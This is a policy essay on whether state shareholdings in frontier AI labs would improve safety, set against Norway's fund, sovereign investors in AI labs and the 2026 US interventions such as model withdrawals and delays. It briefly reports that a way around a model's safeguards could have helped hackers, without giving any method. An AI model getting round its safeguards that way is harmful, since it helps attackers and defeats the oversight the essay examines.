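The fund has tried to measure whether its engagement with companies on climate change affects what they do. It compared 59 companies that it had urged to set net-zero emissions targets with similar companies it had not approached. Between 2021 and 2025, 17% of the 59 set science-based targets, as did 2% to 16% of the companies in the comparison groups, depending on how the fund chose those groups.

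NBIM concludes that its engagement can play a role, and that the difference held across all the groups. But 17% of 59 companies is ten, and the gap from the closest comparison group is less than one company. The fund also chose which companies to approach, and may have picked ones that were more likely to act. Companies that set a target may not meet it. Even a clear success here would be weak evidence of whether a lab would give up a profitable release.

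In a longer case, Norway's finance ministry asked the central bank in 2013 to raise oil spills in the Niger Delta with the oil companies Eni and Shell. The talks with Shell ended in 2025, after the company sold its onshore business in Nigeria. Shell's shareholders no longer own that business, but selling it did not by itself clean up any oil. An AI lab under similar pressure could transfer a risky project to a company with less demanding owners.

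The evidence on exclusions mostly concerns their effect on the fund's returns. Since 2006, its stock benchmark has returned 0.03 percentage points less a year than it would have without ethical exclusions. Excluding weapons and tobacco companies reduced returns, while excluding companies for their conduct slightly raised them. These figures don't show whether any excluded company behaved better. NBIM is working with researchers in Lausanne to study whether announcing its votes early affects the results and what companies do afterward.

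Critics doubt that Norway's sovereign wealth fund fully uses its power as a shareholder. The campaign group Future in Our Hands examined 23 priority votes at large oil and gas companies in 2025 and found that the fund had opposed directors' re-election in only three, according to ESG News' *Norway Wealth Fund Faces NGO Scrutiny Over Climate Voting Record*. Overall, the fund supported 73 environmental and social proposals in 2025, down from 160 in 2024, IPE (2026) reported. NBIM, which manages the fund, attributes the fall to weaker proposals. Political hostility to such proposals in the United States may also have contributed, though the fund doesn't cite it as a reason.

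### Norway suspends its exclusions

Until November 2025, Norway's central bank could exclude companies from the country's sovereign wealth fund on the advice of an independent Council on Ethics. That year the war in Gaza made the fund's investments a major political issue. In August the fund excluded the American manufacturer Caterpillar over the use of its bulldozers in the Palestinian territories, and the US State Department objected. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, worried that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in big American technology companies that provide services to Israel.

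In November the government appointed a committee to review the rules and suspended new exclusions, though the central bank may still reverse old ones. The fund lost its strongest sanction partly because excluding technology companies might have been too expensive. A US fund with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI labs would face the same difficulty, and officials would probably find it even harder to sell shares in an American company in protest.

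In its report of 15 October 2026, the committee recommended giving the central bank more responsibility for following up on companies, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (NHH, 2026). Its proposal to allow investment in some companies tied to nuclear weapons drew a furious reaction, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). Schjerva (2026) warned in an opinion piece, *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* ("Are we rewarding the bully in the White House?"), that Google, Microsoft and Tesla could in practice be largely safe from exclusion.

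Norway doesn't regulate Google, and its government holds its Equinor shares separately from its sovereign wealth fund. Norway therefore avoids the worst conflict of interest that a US fund would create, between protecting an investment and regulating the company. Even so, politics influenced which companies the Norwegian fund could punish.

### Alaska and Singapore

Alaska created its Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil income, and the fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Its trustees invest for return, and its public purpose is to provide income, not to reform the companies it invests in.

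Alaska's experience is relevant mainly to the payout. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend from about $2,000 to $1,000, and its size has been one of the most contested issues in state politics since. This supports the concern that voters would resist a slowdown in AI that shrank their payments. However, the Alaskan cut was far larger than the $100 that a 10% fall in the Sanders fund's holdings would cost each person.

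Temasek, one of Singapore's two big state investors, takes much larger stakes than Norway's fund. It owns roughly half of Singapore Airlines and of the telephone company Singtel, enough to decide who sits on their boards, though it leaves daily business decisions to the companies. *When the State Joins the Cap Table* (Iqbal, 2026) describes Singapore as separating political mandates from professional portfolio management. A fund of this type could replace a lab's reckless managers, which Norway's fund couldn't. But because its holdings are more concentrated, it has less of a universal owner's incentive to do so.

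Professional investors can also miss serious problems. Temasek studied the cryptocurrency exchange FTX for about eight months before investing, then lost $275 million when FTX collapsed in 2022 in one of the largest financial frauds in American history. Temasek then cut the pay of the investment team and senior managers. FTX had good reason to hide its fraud from investors, and a lab might likewise have reason to hide a failed safety test.

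### State funds that already own part of the labs

Foreign governments became shareholders in frontier labs before the US government considered doing so. MGX, which Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 to invest in AI, joined OpenAI's funding round that October. In September 2025, Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign fund and GIC, a Singaporean state investor, among its backers. In February 2026, GIC was one of two lead investors in a $30 billion round for Anthropic. MGX, Qatar's fund and Temasek, Singapore's other big state investor, also took part. The announcements included the size of each round but not each fund's contribution.

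None of these funds can direct a lab through ordinary votes. OpenAI's foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's. In 2024, a company belonging to Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi fund, bought about $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares from the bankrupt FTX.

The funds also differ in what they stand to lose from an AI disaster. GIC invests Singapore's reserves across many countries and industries, so it has some of a universal owner's motives. MGX invests in labs, chips and data centres, so its returns depend on the AI industry growing quickly. It was one of the first backers of OpenAI's Stargate project. Its chairman is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, so the state's interest in having advanced AI may matter as much as the returns.

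Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his worries about such investors in a July 2025 memo to staff that *WIRED* obtained. He disliked enriching authoritarian governments, but thought that a company could hardly operate if it never let any bad person benefit from its success. He also feared that the prospect of more money in later rounds would give these investors "soft power" over the company. He proposed seeking purely financial investments and refusing any further demands. Qatar's fund joined Anthropic's next funding round less than two months later.

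A fund can have this kind of influence without votes. A lab that hopes for another $10 billion from a fund has a reason to avoid annoying it, whether the fund wants more safety testing or a data centre in the Gulf. Amodei was worried about the second kind of demand. The fund has less leverage when a lab can easily raise money elsewhere, as Anthropic now can. The US government would keep its leverage even after a lab no longer needed its investment, because it would still regulate the lab and buy from it.

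Public statements don't reliably show whether these funds press labs on safety. Even Norway's fund, which is unusually open, publishes the subjects of its meetings but not what it asked for. Outsiders might be unable to tell a fund that had privately persuaded a lab to delay a model from one that had never mentioned safety.

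## How governments have steered AI labs without owning them

In June 2026 the US government kept the newest models of two frontier labs off the open market without owning shares in either lab. That year it also fought Anthropic over military uses of its models and investigated whether labs had broken consumer protection law. A government evidently has a lot of power over a lab without owning stock, and how officials used that power is the best available guide to what owning shares would add.

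### The June order and the unpublished framework

Officials' worries began with Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It invites labs to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

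The order addresses only one security risk, hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The order also disclaims any compulsory licensing and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a lab that felt unfairly treated couldn't sue under it.

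Some of this access predates the order. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump, sees the order as formalising the labs' existing practice of giving trusted security teams early access.

Officials went over the finished framework with selected companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It restricts which employees can open a model during the review, requires detailed access logs and divides the review among several officials instead of giving it to one office (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). That division makes it harder for one official to favour a lab, but it also means that a lab with a complaint has no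 single official to take it to. Smaller labs objected to the secrecy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). They may one day have to meet rules that their larger competitors have seen and they haven't.

Semafor pointed out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. It also suspected that the government had little to hide, because good ways of evaluating these models barely exist yet. If so, publishing the framework would not improve the reviews much, but outsiders could see how limited they were.

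### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) explained that Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it couldn't easily tell which users were foreign nationals. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

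The government's stated purpose was national security. News reports described a way around Fable's safeguards that could have helped hackers, and if the government believed them, it had a legitimate reason to act quickly. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had apparently acted on a report from Amazon, not on a formal test or an agreed threshold. Given the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Transformer could not tell whether the officials' motive was fear of the model or dislike of the company.

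The legal basis was also weak. Export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is doubtful that this covers a chatbot, partly because the answers a foreign user might request don't exist yet. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the control list, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025. Challenging the order would still have been difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies. That leaves companies to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

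Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, instead of holding the open launch it had planned. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without prior approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. OpenAI said it didn't want this process to "become the long-term default", RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported. On 8 July, news came that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

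Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, that the government now decides what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them. His October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), asks which models the secret framework covers, who has access to it and whether labs may still share models with foreign governments. Four months after the order, nobody outside the process could answer these basic questions.

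The two articles give one expert's view, but others had reached the same view independently. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the GPT-5.6 delay as a sign that the policy applied to the whole industry and not just to Anthropic. That seems mostly right, although OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after its own. The timing may explain this difference in treatment just as well as hostility does.

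After the June order, Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block any mandatory permit scheme that lacked a legal basis. OpenAI agreed to the delay, so the courts had no chance to intervene. A lab that needs the government's goodwill has little reason to sue over two weeks of lost sales, so an informal licensing system can last even if a formal one would be illegal.

It's unclear whether either intervention made anyone safer, because the government has not published what its officials tested in those weeks or what the labs changed. The suspension may have prevented serious attacks if Anthropic repaired its safeguards in June, but if only the politics changed, customers lost a useful product for 19 days without any benefit.

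A government director on Anthropic's board might not have helped, because Anthropic may have had no inside knowledge for a director to pass on. According to the news reports that Paul, Weiss cites, the government itself and a company using the models had found the way around the safeguards.

Reports of OpenAI's 5% offer appeared six days after the GPT-5.6 delay. Altman had first suggested a government stake in early 2025, so the delay did not give him the idea. The government could already hold back OpenAI's model when the company offered it shares, and it would have kept that power if it had refused them.

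### The Pentagon's label and the consumer investigation

After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". The label normally applies to suppliers whose products an enemy could use to sabotage or spy on military systems. Huddleston and DeHaven object that the Pentagon could instead have cancelled the contract and bought from someone else.

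The Pentagon wanted freedom to use the models as it chose, which would have meant removing safeguards. This case counts against the hope that public control will make AI safer. The pressure may also have influenced other companies. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic, and thinks OpenAI took note.

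This intervention was the most open to review. Anthropic sued, so the administration has had to defend itself in federal court, where it denies that it retaliated unlawfully. The June interventions led to no similar public argument.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported.

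The FTC's investigation relies on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices and comes closer to ordinary product safety than anything else the government did. The FTC can subpoena internal records without a seat on the board. A company can contest the subpoena, because the FTC needs a court order to enforce it. But deception law depends heavily on what a company has promised. A lab that publishes detailed safety commitments gives investigators more to hold against it than a lab that promises nothing, so the investigation could discourage such commitments.

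The government also tried persuasion. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It was the government's broadest safety measure and its least enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding.

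### The "soft nationalization" forecast

In 2024, a group of AI governance researchers predicted that the United States would gradually add controls over its AI labs as national security concerns grew, rather than take them over in a single effort like the Manhattan Project. They called this soft nationalization, and expected full public ownership only as a last resort. Their list of possible controls included early access to models, export restrictions, limits on customers, government directors, golden shares and minority stakes of 10 to 25%.

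By the autumn of 2026 the government had used the first three and was discussing ownership stakes. The forecasters had also expected the government not to slow AI development unless China agreed to do the same. That forecast has held so far, since the June interventions delayed releases by a few weeks but did not stop any lab from training its next model.

They were less successful in guessing what would provoke the government. Their illustrative examples were foreign rivals luring away American researchers in 2027 and China making a breakthrough in autonomous weapons in 2029. The actual trigger was an American model that was good at hacking. They also assumed that the government would act to protect national security, and the supply-chain label fits that assumption poorly.

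One reader objected at the time that governments regulate most industries heavily without anyone calling it nationalisation. The term covers everything from a reporting rule to a 51% stake, so the forecast was likely to come true in some form. The forecast's most useful claim is that a government can usually satisfy its security concerns by combining several controls, without owning the labs. The events of 2026 support this claim for hacking, but they provide little evidence about dangers that officials have not yet tried to control.

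### Seven ways to influence a lab

The table compares two forms of ownership with five alternatives. It assumes that Congress or a state legislature has passed a reasonably well-written law where one is needed.

| Lever | Does it reach decisions no rule foresaw? | Does it give inside information? | Does it cover labs the state doesn't own? | Does it survive a change of government? | Is the regulator free to say no? |
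| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing and testing | If the agency may act on suspicion | Yes, about the models it tests | Yes | Yes, unless the legislature repeals it | Yes |
| Disclosure law | No, but it may expose them | Some, including to the public | Yes | Yes, unless the legislature repeals it | Yes |
| Liability | Yes, but after the harm | Through lawsuits | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
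| Tax on profits | No | Only about finances | Yes | Until the next tax law | Mostly |
| Procurement | If the contract leaves room | What the contract requires | Only suppliers | Until the contract ends | Less so if officials want the product |
| Voting stake | If the state has enough votes | Through directors | No | The shares do, but their use may change | Least of all |
| Golden share | Only those on its list | What its terms grant | No | The share does, but its use may change | Mostly, because little money is at stake |

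Licensing does well in the table because the law is assumed to be a good one. A rule that applies only above a technical threshold can miss the models that matter. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would have missed some that were clearly at the frontier, and that labs now update their models almost weekly. Ball would instead regulate the company, including its internal processes and the models it never releases. An agency with that authority could inspect most of what a government-appointed director could.

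How long a rule lasts depends on who makes it. Biden's 2023 order required labs to report on their most powerful models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) recounts that Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, then signed the voluntary version 17 months later. An act of Congress would be harder to undo. But the James Madison Institute warns that a power to hold back models would "inevitably become a tool of political power" for whichever administration inherits it. "Inevitably" is too strong, since American officials have licensed medicines for decades with fairly little political abuse of that power, though the warning is more persuasive when officials use such a power in secret.

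A licensing law might also face a free speech challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech but recommends including constitutional protections anyway. In other fields, such protections have included short deadlines and a quick hearing before a judge, which would also have helped Anthropic in June.

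Disclosure laws already apply to the largest labs. California requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see from using their own models internally. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Developers can appeal to the EU's courts. The Commission owns no shares in Anthropic, but by 1 June it had secured an agreement for access to Mythos.

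California's law doesn't depend on who is president, though the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* named California as a likely target. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade Congress or the courts to override it.

Liability can cover decisions that legislators didn't foresee, because a court can decide afterwards whether a lab was careless. Its weakness is that a catastrophe could cost more than the lab is worth. Ball proposes letting labs volunteer for inspection by government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. In the earlier algebra, this protection lowers *L*, so shareholders would want even fewer precautions and the inspectors would have to insist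 on them. Labs would choose their own inspectors and might prefer lenient ones. Ball includes safeguards against inspectors competing on leniency, but the proposal depends on how well those safeguards work.

An agency can write safety tests into a procurement contract without a new law. But a lab can decline the contract, and an agency that wants a model quickly is not an ideal judge of whether to wait for it. The Pentagon used the supply-chain label to turn a purchasing decision into a punishment for a company that refused its terms.

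None of these tools works well against foreign models that anyone can download, and a government stake in OpenAI wouldn't either. The August framework applies to closed models that companies submit voluntarily, and it explicitly doesn't restrict open models after release. One lobbyist told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for leading Chinese models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

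### Taxing the gains instead

Much of the case for public stakes is about sharing the profits from AI, which a tax could do without the government owning shares. A surcharge of about 4 percentage points on AI companies' profits would raise the same revenue as a 5% passive stake. Matching a 50% stake would require a surcharge of 39.5 points.

The main difference between a stake and a surcharge is timing. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion on the day it changed hands. The company would have to earn nearly $1.1 trillion in taxable profit before a 4-point surcharge raised that much. A lab that spends everything it earns on chips may report little profit for years, and companies are good at moving profits to wherever taxes are lowest. Shares also rise in value as soon as investors expect large profits, before there are any profits to tax.

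The tax is better for regulators because it covers every lab that earns a profit in the country and doesn't tie the government to one company's share price. It also doesn't depend on labs volunteering, although Congress has to pass it.

A profits tax, like a passive stake, would not make labs more careful. If a lab can deduct the cost of a precaution, the tax reduces that cost and the loss the precaution prevents by the same fraction, so the precaution is worth taking in the same cases as before. A tax on something dangerous, such as very large training runs, could change behaviour, but it would fall equally on careful and careless labs unless someone could measure the danger.

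Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences. If a licence allowed $10 billion of sales, the government would gain $1.5 billion by granting it and nothing by refusing. That gives officials a financial reason to approve licences they are supposed to judge on security grounds. A similar fee on each approved AI model would be worse for safety than a 5% stake.

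### Inside the lab or outside it

The case for ownership is strongest before a model is released. The June order gives the government access for a period that ends when a lab shares its model with others, so a model that the lab keeps for its own research may never go through the review. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, found in November that technical expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up. A director who attended every board meeting could ask about an unreleased model months before any regulator had a reason to, and could argue for a delay while it would still cause little disruption.

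Regulators in other industries get much of the inside access that a board seat would give them, without owning shares. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently stations its own inspectors at American nuclear plants. Inspectors at an AI lab could watch tests and talk to the staff who run them. They couldn't vote on the company's strategy, so a government-appointed director would have more influence over decisions such as merging with a rival or cutting the safety budget.

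The case for regulation is that it can treat all labs equally, give public reasons and allow an appeal. Washington's informal system in June offered almost none of this. Companies had welcomed a president who promised to leave them alone, but by the end of the month some people in the industry were yearning for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

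The same officials would probably run either a public shareholding or a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to compare a well-run public shareholder with the regulation of June 2026, or an ideal licensing agency with a politicised owner. An administration that gives a lab 90 minutes to comply with an order is unlikely to become patient and transparent once it has a board seat. As a shareholder it would keep its export controls, contracts and subpoenas, so the practical choice is between regulation alone and regulation plus a shareholding.

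Regulation and partial state ownership can work together if the law comes first. Congress could give an agency the power to stop dangerous models and send in inspectors, use a tax to share the profits, and then decide whether a stake would still add anything. The June order has already produced one useful part of this, the government's test of dangerous abilities. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the test provides the groundwork a compulsory system would need, even though the order rules one out.

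If a government takes shares in a lab before it legislates, the shares could take the place of the law, as Intel's stock replaced most of the obligations attached to its grants. Officials who had announced the stake as a victory would find it awkward to refuse if the lab asked for relief from safety rules.
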